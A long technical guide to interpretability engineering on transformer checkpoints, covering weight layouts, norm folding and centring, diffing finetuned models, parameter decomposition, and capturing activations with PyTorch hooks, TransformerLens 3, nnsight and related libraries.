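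Some checkpoints combine the query, key and value weights in one tensor. semran1's *qwen3_think_ft / state_dict_shape.json*, a list of tensor shapes from a user's finetune of a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, has a `qkv_proj` of shape [5120, 2048]. The output matrix takes 4,096 inputs, so the queries must fill 4,096 rows. That leaves 512 rows each for keys and values, or four heads of 128. If the parts are stacked in the usual order, rows 0 to 4,095 are queries, the next 512 are keys, and the last 512 are values. The model's loading code shows the actual order, which can't be determined from the shape alone. GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, for example, put each head's query, key and value rows next to each other, and cutting such a matrix into three consecutive parts gives matrices of the right shape with the wrong contents.

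The same file stacks the experts' weights, so `gate_up_proj` has the shape [128, 1536, 2048], which is 128 experts, each with two 768-row expansions joined together. The tensor `mlp.gate.weight`, of shape [128, 2048], is the router that chooses among the experts, not the gating inside an MLP.

Transposition is the hardest difference to notice. GPT-2's checkpoint stores weight matrices with inputs before outputs, the reverse of the usual PyTorch convention. The shape of a rectangular matrix reveals this, but GPT-2's attention output matrix is 768 × 768, so its shape is the same either way. Libraries may also transpose weights. TransformerLens provides attention weights in the shape [heads, width, head size], so its query matrix for one head is the transpose of the corresponding rows in Qwen's file.

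Shared key-value heads need no conversion, only the pairing described earlier, so query head 5 of Qwen3-8B goes with key-value head 1.

Low-precision checkpoints store small numbers together with scale factors. One common 8-bit floating-point format gives each 128 × 128 square of a matrix its own scale s, and the weight is

Wᵢⱼ = s(⌊i/128⌋, ⌊j/128⌋) · qᵢⱼ

where q is the stored number. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 1,024 of these scales. Leaving them out does more than shrink the matrix, because it changes the squares' sizes relative to one another, and so every result computed from them. DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint adds a trap by naming the scales `weight_scale_inv`, although the reader has to multiply by them.

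Integer formats such as GPTQ also use an offset z, so that W = s · (q − z), usually with one s and one z for each group of, say, 128 inputs. They pack several integers into one 32-bit word, so the shape in the header is smaller than the real matrix's shape. Dequantising recovers the weights that the compressed model uses, which differ from the original weights by the rounding error.

### Folding the gain and bias into the next matrix

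If a researcher takes the dot product of a neuron's output vector with a row of a later query matrix and ignores the normalisation gain between them, some coordinates are weighted far too heavily and others too lightly. Folding corrects this by multiplying the gain into the query matrix.

LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a gain g and adds a bias b. Let n be the vector after the division but before the gain. If the next layer multiplies by W and adds its own bias c, the result is

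W(g ⊙ n + b) + c = (W · diag(g)) · n + (W · b + c)

where ⊙ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate and diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. The layer therefore computes the same thing with the new matrix W′ = W · diag(g) and the new bias c′ = W · b + c, and the normalisation has no gain or bias left. In practice, one multiplies column j of W by gⱼ.

RMSNorm has no bias, so only the gain needs folding. In Qwen3-8B, the `input_layernorm` gain goes into the query, key and value matrices. The `post_attention_layernorm` gain, which is applied just before the MLP, goes into `gate_proj` and `up_proj`, and the final gain goes into the unembedding. Google's Gemma models store the gain minus one, so 1 has to be added before folding. The gains on each head's queries and keys can't be folded. An input-dependent division separates them from the query and key matrices before them, and the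 next step is the position rotation, which isn't a learned matrix.

LayerNorm's division also remains, and no fixed matrix can absorb it because it depends on the input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 models until they worked without LayerNorm. This raised the loss of GPT-2 XL, the largest, by only 0.03. In the resulting models, one can compute each component's direct effect on the logits exactly. But these models differ from the originals. For instance, the original GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" that are inactive in the versions without LayerNorm.

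### Why centring works for LayerNorm only

Centring is a second simplification, which relies on LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. If every coordinate of x increases by the same amount a, the mean also increases by a, and the subtraction removes it:

(x + a · 1) − mean(x + a · 1) = x − mean(x)

LayerNorm subtracts the residual stream's mean before each layer, so the mean doesn't affect any layer's output. One can therefore subtract the mean from each embedding row, from each column of the attention and MLP output matrices, and from their biases, without changing any prediction.

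Centring the matrices that write to Qwen3-8B's residual stream would produce a different model, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. For example, centring x = (3, 1) gives (1, −1). Without gain or bias, LayerNorm maps both vectors to (1, −1), while RMSNorm maps (3, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

Centring the unembedding is a separate operation that is valid for either kind of normalisation. It subtracts the matrix's average row from every row. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output.

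### What TransformerLens 3 changed

TransformerLens used to fold and centre weights by default when it loaded a model. Version 3.0, which its maintainer Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, introduced a loader called TransformerBridge that does neither. It keeps Hugging Face's weights and runs Hugging Face's own code for the model, so it produces the same numbers. The old loader, `HookedTransformer`, still works, so projects that keep using it should get the same results as before. Switching to TransformerBridge can change the results of the rest of a project's code.

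Direct logit attribution is the method most vulnerable to errors from raw weights. It multiplies one layer's output by rows of the unembedding to estimate how much that layer raised each logit. Older code relies on the unembedding already including the final gain. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the attributions are wrong when the gain is missing, as it is with raw weights. The code still runs without an error message.

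Saved probes can also give wrong scores when applied to activations from a different loader. If a probe with weights w was fitted to GPT-2's centred residual stream, applying it to a raw hidden state h changes its score by mean(h) · Σⱼwⱼ, which varies from token to token. For Qwen3-8B, folding leaves the residual stream unchanged, but the output of each normalisation layer no longer includes the gain, so activations captured there differ between the two loaders.

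Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the old processing. It overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and the documentation warns against calling it twice. Processed logits differ from Hugging Face's mainly because centring the unembedding shifts them. The same page attributes the difference to folding, but that can't be the main reason, since it also describes folding as mathematically equivalent. Centring the other matrices is invalid for RMSNorm, which the page doesn't mention, so for a model like Qwen3-8B it would be prudent to set `center_writing_weights=False` and check that the output probabilities stay the same.

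### The products of a head's matrices

Once the weights are in a common form, a researcher can ask what an attention head would do with any input. For one head of Qwen3-8B, let Q, K and V be its [128, 4096] slices of the query, key and value matrices, with the gain folded in, and let O be its [4096, 128] slice of the output matrix.

The head's value and output matrices always act together. If the head attends fully to a token with normalised vector n, it adds O · V · n to the residual stream. The product OV is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that maps any vector the head could read to what it writes. Its rank is at most 128 because V reduces the input to 128 numbers. A head can therefore read at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096, and it ignores any part of its input that is perpendicular to them. Since four query heads share each value matrix, heads 4 to 7 read the same directions and can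 differ only in what they write and where they attend.

In a plain transformer without position rotation, the query and key matrices combine in the same way. The score between tokens i and j is nᵢᵀ(QᵀK)nⱼ/√128, so QᵀK, which also has rank at most 128, determines which pairs of vectors score highly. The products are more informative than the separate matrices. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M, replacing V with MV and O with OM⁻¹ can change every value coordinate but leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

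Qwen3-8B rotates its queries and keys, and its score is

sᵢⱼ = nᵢᵀ Qᵀ D R(j − i) E K nⱼ / (√128 · rms(Qnᵢ) · rms(Knⱼ))

where D and E are diagonal matrices of the query and key gains, R(j − i) is the rotation for the distance between the tokens, and rms is the root mean square. Instead of one matrix per head there is one for every distance, so "what this head looks for" has no single answer.

The query-key match can still be partly read from the weights, because the 64 pairs of coordinates rotate at very different speeds. The fastest pair turns by a full radian per token, but the slowest 21 pairs turn by less than 0.1 radian over 1,000 tokens. A product that uses only those 21 pairs has rank at most 42 and describes a match that hardly depends on distance within that range. Of the two rms factors in the denominator, the query's scales all of its scores equally and doesn't affect their order.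 The key's factor is a further difficulty because it depends on the input and differs from token to token, so it can change which token scores highest.

The rotation does not touch the values, so OV escapes these complications.

### Neurons, singular vectors and the vocabulary

When an MLP neuron is active, it adds its column of `down_proj` to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. To see which words this favours, one can apply the final gain to the column and take its dot product with every row of the unembedding. If d is the neuron's column, g the final gain and uₜ the unembedding row of token t, the score for that token is

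uₜ · (g ⊙ d)

The neuron directly raises the logits of the tokens with the highest scores. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reviews the fairly small literature on interpreting weights and cites 2023 work that projected parameters into the vocabulary this way.

The resulting lists of words can look convincing, but they have two weaknesses. First, a neuron's activation in Qwen3-8B is the product of two numbers and can be negative, in which case the neuron suppresses the words on its list. The weights alone don't show which sign is more common. Second, the calculation skips all later blocks, which read the same vector and may react to it. This matters much more for a neuron in the fifth block than for one in the last, where it has little effect.

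Neurons are one way to divide an MLP into parts. (Researchers disagree about how meaningful they are, a dispute for a later section.) A whole matrix, or a product such as OV, has no such ready-made parts, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to obtain some. It writes a matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term projects the input onto a direction v, multiplies by the strength σ, and outputs the result along u. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. One head's OV matrix has at most 128 terms, and a researcher can interpret each u by applying the unembedding to it, as with a neuron's column. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* names Millidge and Black (2022) and Meller and Berkouk (2023) among those who have applied matrix decompositions to weights.

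SVD produces perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix's rank, but there is no reason to expect a model's learned functions to fit either constraint. The signs are also arbitrary, since flipping both u and v leaves the term unchanged, so a list of promoted words could equally be a list of suppressed ones.

### Comparing a base model with its finetuned version

The same tools work on the difference between two checkpoints. Qwen publishes Qwen3-8B-Base separately from Qwen3-8B, and the two have the same tensor names and shapes, so one can subtract them one matrix at a time without loading either model in full:

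ΔW = W(finetuned) − W(base)

Let ΔW be the change in a weight matrix W during finetuning. The size of ΔW relative to W shows which matrices finetuning changed most, and the SVD of ΔW shows whether the change is concentrated in a few directions. If the developer used LoRA, which saves memory by training only two thin matrices and adding their product to W, then ΔW has a low rank, perhaps 16.

Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than half that when the developer saves the file. Zeros in ΔW therefore don't prove that training didn't change those weights. Rounding after a LoRA merge also adds a little noise to the whole matrix, so the measured rank of ΔW is full, and one has to look for a sharp drop in the singular values to find the rank of the update.

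It's better to subtract folded matrices than raw ones. If finetuning doubled a gain and halved the corresponding column of the next matrix, both raw tensors would look very different, but the model would compute exactly what it did before. Folding makes the two changes cancel.

Some differences between the two models are in their configuration files, not their weights. The finetuned model, Qwen3-8B, ends its text with token 151,645 and allows 40,960 positions, while the base model uses token 151,643 and allows 32,768. A large ΔW also isn't necessarily an important one, and the same limitation applies to everything in this section so far.

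### Weights do not show which inputs occur

A weight matrix defines an output for every possible input, but only some inputs ever reach it. If C is the average of nnᵀ over the normalised vectors that occur in real text, the mean squared length of the matrix's output is

mean |Wn|² = trace(W C Wᵀ)

The checkpoint contains the weight matrix W but not the input statistics C. A direction with a singular value of 10 contributes nothing if no input has a component along it, while a direction with a singular value of 1 can dominate the output if inputs along it are large and frequent. A head's query-key product may also give a very high score to a pair of vectors that never appear in the same text. To find out which vectors occur, one has to run the model and decide which prompts are typical.

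### Splitting weights by what each input uses

Because of this limit, parameter decomposition uses data to decide how to divide the weights. The idea is that, on any one input, a model uses only a small part of what it has learned, so weights that are repeatedly needed together probably belong to the same mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each of its components was as large as the whole model, so each would take 16.4 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B.

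Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents uvᵀ. Each has rank one, like the terms of an SVD, but they needn't be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. For each input, a small network predicts the importance γ of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

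m = γ + (1 − γ) · r

with r drawn at random between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with γ = 1 stays intact, while one with γ = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training requires the altered model to give the same output as the original, and the subcomponents to add up to the original weights. It also penalises high values of γ, so the method can call a subcomponent important only if removing it would do damage.

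SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some that the earlier method had handled poorly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) later extended SPD to small transformers.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026), a successor to the SPD work, moves on to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It replaces SPD's random removals with an adversarial search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This test is much stricter because random removals can miss the worst cases. For example, two supposedly unimportant subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one changes the output.

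They found that subcomponents of the attention matrices typically spanned several heads, so the single-head products described earlier may show only a fragment of a computation, or fragments of several. In one case, a query subcomponent that responds to certain forms of "to be" interacts with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. They measured these interactions both from the weights alone and with data. They also used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

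The paper reports that its method achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, a popular alternative that imitates a layer with a simpler network fitted to the layer's activations. This is encouraging, but the comparison comes from the method's own developers, and the model is about 120 times smaller than Qwen3-8B. The importance values also depend on the training text, so a subcomponent that appears unnecessary there could still matter for a kind of prompt the text doesn't contain.

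## Capturing activations on one machine

Activations exist only while the model is running, so they have to be copied during the run. The basic tool for this in PyTorch is the hook, a function that PyTorch calls with the inputs and outputs of a chosen part of the model when that part runs. Qwen3-8B fits on one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and about twenty lines of code are enough to save the activations from one of its layers.

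### How a forward hook works

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. Each module has a `forward` method, which does its computation, and may contain weights and smaller modules. In Hugging Face's version of Qwen3-8B, the 20th block is `model.model.layers[19]`, and its attention layer is `model.model.layers[19].self_attn`. Looping over `model.named_modules()` and printing each name is the quickest way to find the right module.

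To attach a function, the researcher passes it to the module's `register_forward_hook` method. Nothing runs yet, because PyTorch only adds the function to a dictionary that belongs to the module. When the model's code later calls the module, PyTorch goes through these steps:

1. It runs any pre-hooks, which receive the module's inputs and may change them.
2. It runs `forward`.
3. It calls each forward hook with three arguments: the module, its inputs and its output.
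4. If a hook returns anything other than `None`, that value replaces the output.
5. It returns the output to the code that called the module.

Hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, and each receives the values left by the previous one. A hook that records a layer therefore gets the original values if the researcher registered it before a hook that edits the layer, and the edited values if they registered it after. The hooks run in the code that surrounds `forward`, so calling `module.forward(x)` directly instead of `module(x)` skips them.

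The hook fires each time the module runs, which may be more than once per prompt. If Qwen3-8B generates 20 tokens after "The capital of France is", the hook fires 20 times, first with all five prompt tokens and then with one new token each time. A hook that always saves under the same name keeps only the activations from the last time it fired. The run yields 24 hidden states for 25 tokens because the model never processes the last token it generates.

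By default, the hook receives only positional inputs. Hugging Face's Qwen3 code passes the hidden state to the attention layer by keyword, so a pre-hook on `self_attn` gets an empty tuple and `args[0]` raises an error. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` passes the keyword inputs to it as an extra argument.

A hook can replace a block's output in one line. If `direction` is a vector of 4,096 numbers, `return output + 4 * direction` adds four times that vector to the residual stream at every token, and all later blocks compute on the result. A hook can also edit a tensor in place and return nothing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write their "truth" to "lie" edit this way, with a pre-hook on `down_proj`.

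A hook meant only to save an output can accidentally replace it. The one-line hook `lambda m, a, out: saved.setdefault("h", out)` does this because `setdefault` returns the value already stored under that key. On the second prompt, the hook returns the first prompt's activation, and PyTorch uses it in place of the second prompt's output. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the run finishes without an error.

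Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` removes the hook from the module's dictionary. PyTorch also has global forward hooks, which run for every module in the program, before the module's own hooks. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* recommends them only for debugging and profiling, but they're useful for printing the order in which an unfamiliar model's modules run.

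### Saving one layer of Qwen3-8B

This program saves the residual stream after 20 blocks for one prompt:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "Qwen/Qwen3-8B"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.bfloat16).to("cuda")
inputs = tokenizer("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")

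saved = {}

def keep(module, args, output):
    hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["hidden"] = hidden.detach().to("cpu", copy=True)

handle = model.model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(keep)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**inputs)
finally:
    handle.remove()

torch.save({"ids": inputs["input_ids"].cpu(), "hidden": saved["hidden"]}, "block20.pt")
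```

The code first imports PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The next three lines name the model, load its tokeniser, and load its weights at 16 bits before moving them to the GPU. Older releases of Transformers call the `dtype` argument `torch_dtype`. `inputs` holds the five token IDs and a mask that marks which positions contain text.

`saved` is a dictionary defined outside the hook, so its contents remain after the hook returns. Inside `keep`, the first line takes the first element if the module returned a tuple and the whole output if it returned a tensor. The second line detaches the tensor from the gradient records and copies it to main memory. `keep` has no `return` statement, so it returns `None` and the model continues with its original output.

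The next line registers the hook on the 20th block and keeps the handle. `torch.no_grad()` stops PyTorch from recording the run for gradients, and `model(**inputs)` runs the model, which fires the hook once. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if the run crashes. The last line writes the token IDs and the activation to one file. The saved tensor has the shape [1, 5, 4096].

Getting hidden states doesn't require a hook, because Transformers returns all 37 of them when the call includes `output_hidden_states=True`. A hook is still useful for keeping one of them without holding the other 36 in memory, and it is necessary to capture most other tensors or to replace activations.

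The program also unnecessarily runs the last 16 blocks and the unembedding after the hook has finished. Calling `model.model(**inputs)` skips the unembedding, whose logits would take 2.5 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. To skip the blocks as well, the hook can raise an exception that the surrounding code catches.

### Tensors inside a block

A forward hook gets the output of a module, and a pre-hook gets its input. Many of the tensors inside a block are the input or output of some module, though often not the one whose name suggests it:

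| Tensor in the 20th block | Module within `layers[19]` | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the block | the block itself | Forward hook, the output |
| Attention output | `self_attn` | Forward hook, first element of the output |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | `post_attention_layernorm` | Pre-hook, the input |
| MLP output | `mlp` | Forward hook, the output |
| MLP neurons | `mlp.down_proj` | Pre-hook, the input |
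| Weighted values of all heads | `self_attn.o_proj` | Pre-hook, the input |
| Queries after normalisation | `self_attn.q_norm` | Forward hook, the output |
| Queries after rotation | none | No hook reaches them |
| Attention scores before the softmax | none | No hook reaches them |

Hooks can't capture the last two rows because Qwen3's attention code computes them with plain function calls inside `forward`, and PyTorch runs hooks only where one module calls another. The attention pattern is a partial exception because `self_attn` returns it as the second element of its output with the eager implementation, but that element is `None` with a fused kernel. Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a guide to a hook-based tool for the institute's own models, suggests either switching to an eager implementation or rewriting the layer's `forward` method to return the pattern.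 Recomputing the pattern, as described earlier, makes both changes unnecessary.

### Wrong values without an error

Mistaking a tuple for a tensor usually causes a crash, because a tuple has no `detach` method. The opposite mistake, taking `output[0]` from a tensor, can give wrong results without raising an error. Even with a single five-token prompt, it changes the shape from [1, 5, 4096] to [5, 4096], so the usual code for the last token, `hidden[:, -1]`, returns the last coordinate of each of the five tokens instead of all 4,096 coordinates of the last token.

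Hooks that replace an attention output have to return a tuple too. The Qwen3 block unpacks the attention layer's output into two variables, so a hook that returns a bare tensor normally causes an unpacking error. With a batch of two prompts, however, Python splits the tensor along the batch dimension and raises no error. The block then uses the first prompt's attention output for both prompts and discards the second prompt's.

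The Kempner Institute tool takes the first element of a tuple, but for more complicated outputs, such as dictionaries, it stores nothing and gives no warning. The guide suggests checking after the first run that every requested layer has a tensor.

Saved values can also change after the hook has run. `detach` returns a new tensor object that shares memory with the original, so if later code adds a layer's output to that memory in place, the saved tensor changes too. The standard Qwen3 code avoids this by creating a new tensor at each addition, but some implementations add in place to save memory, and so do many intervention hooks. Moving the tensor from the GPU to main memory makes a copy. When the model runs on the CPU, however, `.cpu()` returns the original tensor, so the program above sets `copy=True`. To check a capture for this problem, one can save a clone alongside the tensor and compare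 the two after the run.

A slice such as `hidden[:, -1]` is also a view of the full tensor's memory. If a researcher slices out the last of 8,192 tokens on the CPU, `torch.save` writes the whole 67 megabytes to disk instead of 8 kilobytes. Calling `.clone()` on the slice before saving prevents this.

### Running out of memory

By default, PyTorch records how it computed each tensor so that it can compute gradients later. This record refers to the intermediate results of earlier layers and keeps them in GPU memory for as long as the final tensor exists. A hook that stores `output` itself therefore keeps much more than one hidden state in memory. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP intermediates of 20 blocks alone take up about 2 megabytes per token, while the hidden state takes up 8 kilobytes. A 1,000-token prompt then uses 2 gigabytes, and an 80-gigabyte GPU fills up after about 30 such prompts.

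The symptom is memory use that rises with every prompt until the program crashes. The saved tensor's `requires_grad` attribute is also true. Putting the model in evaluation mode doesn't help, because it only switches off training features such as dropout. Either `torch.no_grad()` or `detach` solves the problem, and `no_grad` also avoids building the record at all. A study that needs gradients can't use `no_grad`, so it should compute them for one batch and delete the tensors before starting the next.

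Main memory also fills up, but more slowly. The Kempner guide works through an example with a 7-billion-parameter model and a batch of 16 texts of 4,096 tokens each, and correctly puts one layer's output at about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit numbers. It then gives a total of 256 gigabytes for 32 layers and 2,000 texts, which is far too low. The 2,000 texts make 125 batches, so the total is about 4.3 terabytes. The guide's advice to start with three to five layers is still sound, and so is its advice to expect a run with hooks to take about 1.5 times as long as one without.

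### Hooks that fire too often

Hooks stay on the model until someone removes them. In a notebook, running the same cell twice registers the function twice, and a list that should have 1,000 entries ends up with 2,000. Leftover hooks that edit activations are more harmful. If a steering hook is left on after a crash, it also alters the next "unmodified" run, so the baseline is wrong and nothing in the output shows the error. A researcher can check that `len(module._forward_hooks)` is zero before each experiment.

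Gradient checkpointing causes another kind of duplicate. It saves memory during training by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them when they are needed for gradients. A forward hook fires each time `forward` produces an output, so it can fire in both the original run and the recomputation. A list of captured activations then contains extra entries, with the blocks repeated in reverse order because gradients are computed from the last block to the first. In one of PyTorch's two checkpointing modes, recomputation stops once the needed activations have been recovered, so modules at the end of a block may fire only once while earlier ones fire twice. None of this matters if no gradients are computed. Researchers who do compute them can switch checkpointing off for a model of this size if memory allows.

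### Hooks that never fire

PyTorch's `torch.compile` makes a model faster by translating its Python code into optimised programs that run many steps together. It used to ignore hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated by PyTorch in January 2026) explains that hooks now work by default if the researcher installs them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards. To save time, the compiled model does not check whether its hooks have changed, so a hook added later may never fire, leaving the dictionary empty, and a hook removed later may keep firing. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` restores the check but makes the model somewhat slower.

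Hooks fire in compiled models only under Constable's conditions, although the Kempner guide says they fire without stating any conditions. Even then, the hooks can undo the speed gain from compiling. In the forum thread *Timing model modules*, a user attached timing hooks to a compiled model. PyTorch recompiled parts of the model repeatedly until it reached its recompilation limit, and the model ran slower than the uncompiled version. A participant in *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins* got around a similar problem by marking the hook with `torch._dynamo.disable`, which excludes it from compilation. For a study on one GPU, it's usually simplest not to compile the model.

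Fused code has the same effect even without a compiler. If a block passes the weights of `gate_proj` and `up_proj` to one combined GPU function, it never calls either module, so hooks on them don't fire. Both modules still appear in `named_modules()`, so listing them doesn't reveal the problem.

### TransformerLens 3

Interpretability libraries save researchers from writing hooks and learning each model's module names. Most of them use PyTorch hooks internally (Poupart, 2025, *TDHook*), so the faults above can occur in them too.

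TransformerLens 3 uses a bridge to wrap the modules of a Hugging Face model in general components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block) that have the same capture points in every model. An adapter for each architecture records which module plays which role. Aliases keep older names working, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and `blocks.0.hook_in` both refer to the residual stream before the first block.

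Larson counted 48 supported architectures at the release of version 3.0, Qwen among them. The next major version will remove the older loader, `HookedTransformer`, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. The earlier capture looks like this, with `torch` and the token IDs from the first program:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
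    "Qwen/Qwen3-8B", device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)

with torch.no_grad():
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
        inputs["input_ids"], names_filter="blocks.20.hook_in")

hidden = cache["blocks.20.hook_in"].cpu()
```

The input of `blocks.20` is the same tensor as the output of `layers[19]`. Passing token IDs instead of text prevents the two programs from tokenising the prompt differently. Without `names_filter`, the cache holds the tensors from every capture point. This is convenient for a five-token prompt but impossible for an 8,192-token text, because the attention patterns are too large.

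A researcher can list the names of all capture points in one block by calling `block_hooks(20)`, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. The function `blocks_with` finds the blocks that contain a given component. This matters for hybrid models, which mix attention with other kinds of layer, because their first block doesn't show what the others contain.

### nnsight, in the paper and today

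In nnsight, the researcher writes code that reads or changes the model's internal values inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, and the library executes it as the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built this on what they call an intervention graph. A model's computation is a graph of operations on tensors, and the code in the block adds more operations to it. A connection called a getter passes a tensor from the model to an added operation, and one called a setter passes the result back to an operation in the model, replacing the original tensor.

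The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can use block 5's output to compute a replacement for block 10's, but not the other way round, because block 10 would then depend on itself. In the paper's version of nnsight, the model runs only after the code block ends and the graph is complete. Until then, the variables in the code block are placeholders without values, so an ordinary Python `if` can't test them. Building the graph first lets nnsight store the whole experiment as data or send it to another machine.

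In release 0.8.4, from November 2026, the code in the block instead runs interleaved with the real forward pass, according to nnsight. When the code accesses a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed it and then continues with the actual tensor. The researcher can therefore print a value or branch on it in plain Python. The code must access layers in the order the model runs them, because once it has waited for layer 20, the model has already passed layer 5. Execution is still deferred in the sense that nothing in the block happens until the model runs.

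The release's examples load models with `TransformersModel`, whereas the paper's use `LanguageModel`, so programs copied from the paper may need changes. The Qwen3-8B capture is short:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel(
    "Qwen/Qwen3-8B", dispatch=True, device_map="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)

with torch.no_grad():
    with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
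        hidden = model.model.layers[19].output.save()

hidden = hidden.cpu()
```

`dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately, and `.save()` keeps the tensor after the block ends. The module path is the same as in Hugging Face because nnsight doesn't rename modules by default. It also leaves tuple outputs as tuples, so getting the output tensor of an attention layer requires `.output[0]`.

Since `.output` is the real tensor, the warning about shared memory applies here too. If a researcher saves a layer's output and then zeroes it with `output[:] = 0`, the saved variable will also contain zeros unless they saved a clone. For loops over generated tokens, the release notes recommend a fixed range, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, so that the code after the loop still runs.

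nnsight's most distinctive feature for extraction is `.source`, which gives access to individual operations inside a module's `forward` method. It can reach tensors such as the rotated queries, which ordinary hooks can't. The price is that the experiment now depends on how Hugging Face happened to write that method.

### nnterp, TDHook and pyvene

nnterp is built on nnsight and gets its standard names by renaming modules, so that `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama both become `layers`. It also offers accessors such as `layers_output[19]`, which read or write the tensor whether the block returns a tuple or not. Dumas recommends these over nnsight's own `.output` for that reason. The library also checks each model as it loads, and according to Dumas this caught the change in what Qwen and Llama blocks return on the day it appeared. Logit lenses, steering and a few other common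 methods come built in. Qwen3 is on the list of tested architectures, but the 2025 paper describes a wrapper around nnsight's `LanguageModel`, so it's worth checking which nnsight release a given version of nnterp expects.

TDHook accepts any PyTorch model and stores its results in TensorDicts, a PyTorch format for named groups of tensors. It suits systems of several networks with several inputs and outputs, which are common in reinforcement learning. The researcher first states what to read and what to replace. The library then registers the hooks, runs the model, fills in the placeholders and removes the hooks. This is closer to the deferred design in the NNsight paper than to nnsight's current release. TDHook can also stop the run at a chosen layer. It includes more than 25 ready-made methods.

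Poupart compares TDHook with six other libraries on features chosen "to highlight the tdhook library's strengths". The comparison table lists TransformerLens as having no general interface for interventions, but the library lets users add functions that edit or replace any activation it exposes while the model runs.

pyvene is built around configurations. Instead of writing code that runs between layers, the researcher describes each intervention as data, and the library applies it. Poupart and Dumas both class it as a tool for causal interventions, and Poupart adds that its interventions can be combined.

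### Which tool for which task

| Task | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a few layers for many texts | Plain PyTorch hook | No extra software that could change between releases |
| Look through many capture points on short prompts | TransformerLens 3 | One call returns everything under readable names |
| Continue a project written for older TransformerLens | TransformerLens 3 in compatibility mode | Same names and same processed weights |
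| Compute an edit from other values in the same run | nnsight | Plain Python on real tensors |
| Read or change a step inside a module | nnsight | `.source` reaches what hooks can't |
| Repeat one experiment on several model families | nnterp | Same code for each, with checks at loading |
| Study a system made of several networks | TDHook | Handles multiple inputs and outputs |
| Run many variants of one intervention | pyvene | Only the configuration changes |

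Some researchers need more than any of these offer and write their own instrumentation. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 for *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, with six capture points in each of the model's 80 layers and two more outside them. They released their hook code as a separate package, Hookbox. The same layout on Qwen3-8B would have 218 capture points and produce 1.8 megabytes of activations per token. A project like this can train its lenses on activations as the model produces them, so it doesn't have to save them all.

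## Capturing activations from models spread over many GPUs

The program that saved one layer of Qwen3-8B worked because a single process held the whole model. GLM-5 needs at least nineteen GPUs, and each normally has its own process with its own part of the weights. A hook registered in one process does nothing in the others. The researcher therefore has to register the hook in every process that holds a relevant layer, collect what each one records, and combine the parts correctly.

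### Garçon

Anthropic had this problem by 2021 because its largest models no longer fit on one machine. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe Garçon, the tool the company built to solve it.

A researcher starts a Garçon server by giving it the path to a saved model, then connects to it from a notebook. The server runs one process per GPU, and each process has a number called its rank. Rank 0 listens for requests and broadcasts each one to the others. All the processes execute the request in lockstep, then rank 0 gathers the results and sends them back.

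Garçon gives names such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` to points inside the model. Researchers can attach a function to one of these points as they would a PyTorch hook, except that the function is sent over the network. The Python library cloudpickle turns the function into bytes, and the server runs it where the data is. This lets researchers write a new function in a notebook and use it immediately on a model spread over several machines.

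Sending the function to the data avoids a lot of copying. For example, Anthropic used Garçon to find the texts that activate each MLP neuron most strongly. For Qwen3-8B, returning every neuron's value for 100 million tokens would require transferring 88 terabytes. A function on the server can instead keep the ten highest values for each of the 442,368 neurons, updating them as the model processes the texts. If each value and its position in the text take ten bytes together, the result is 44 megabytes.

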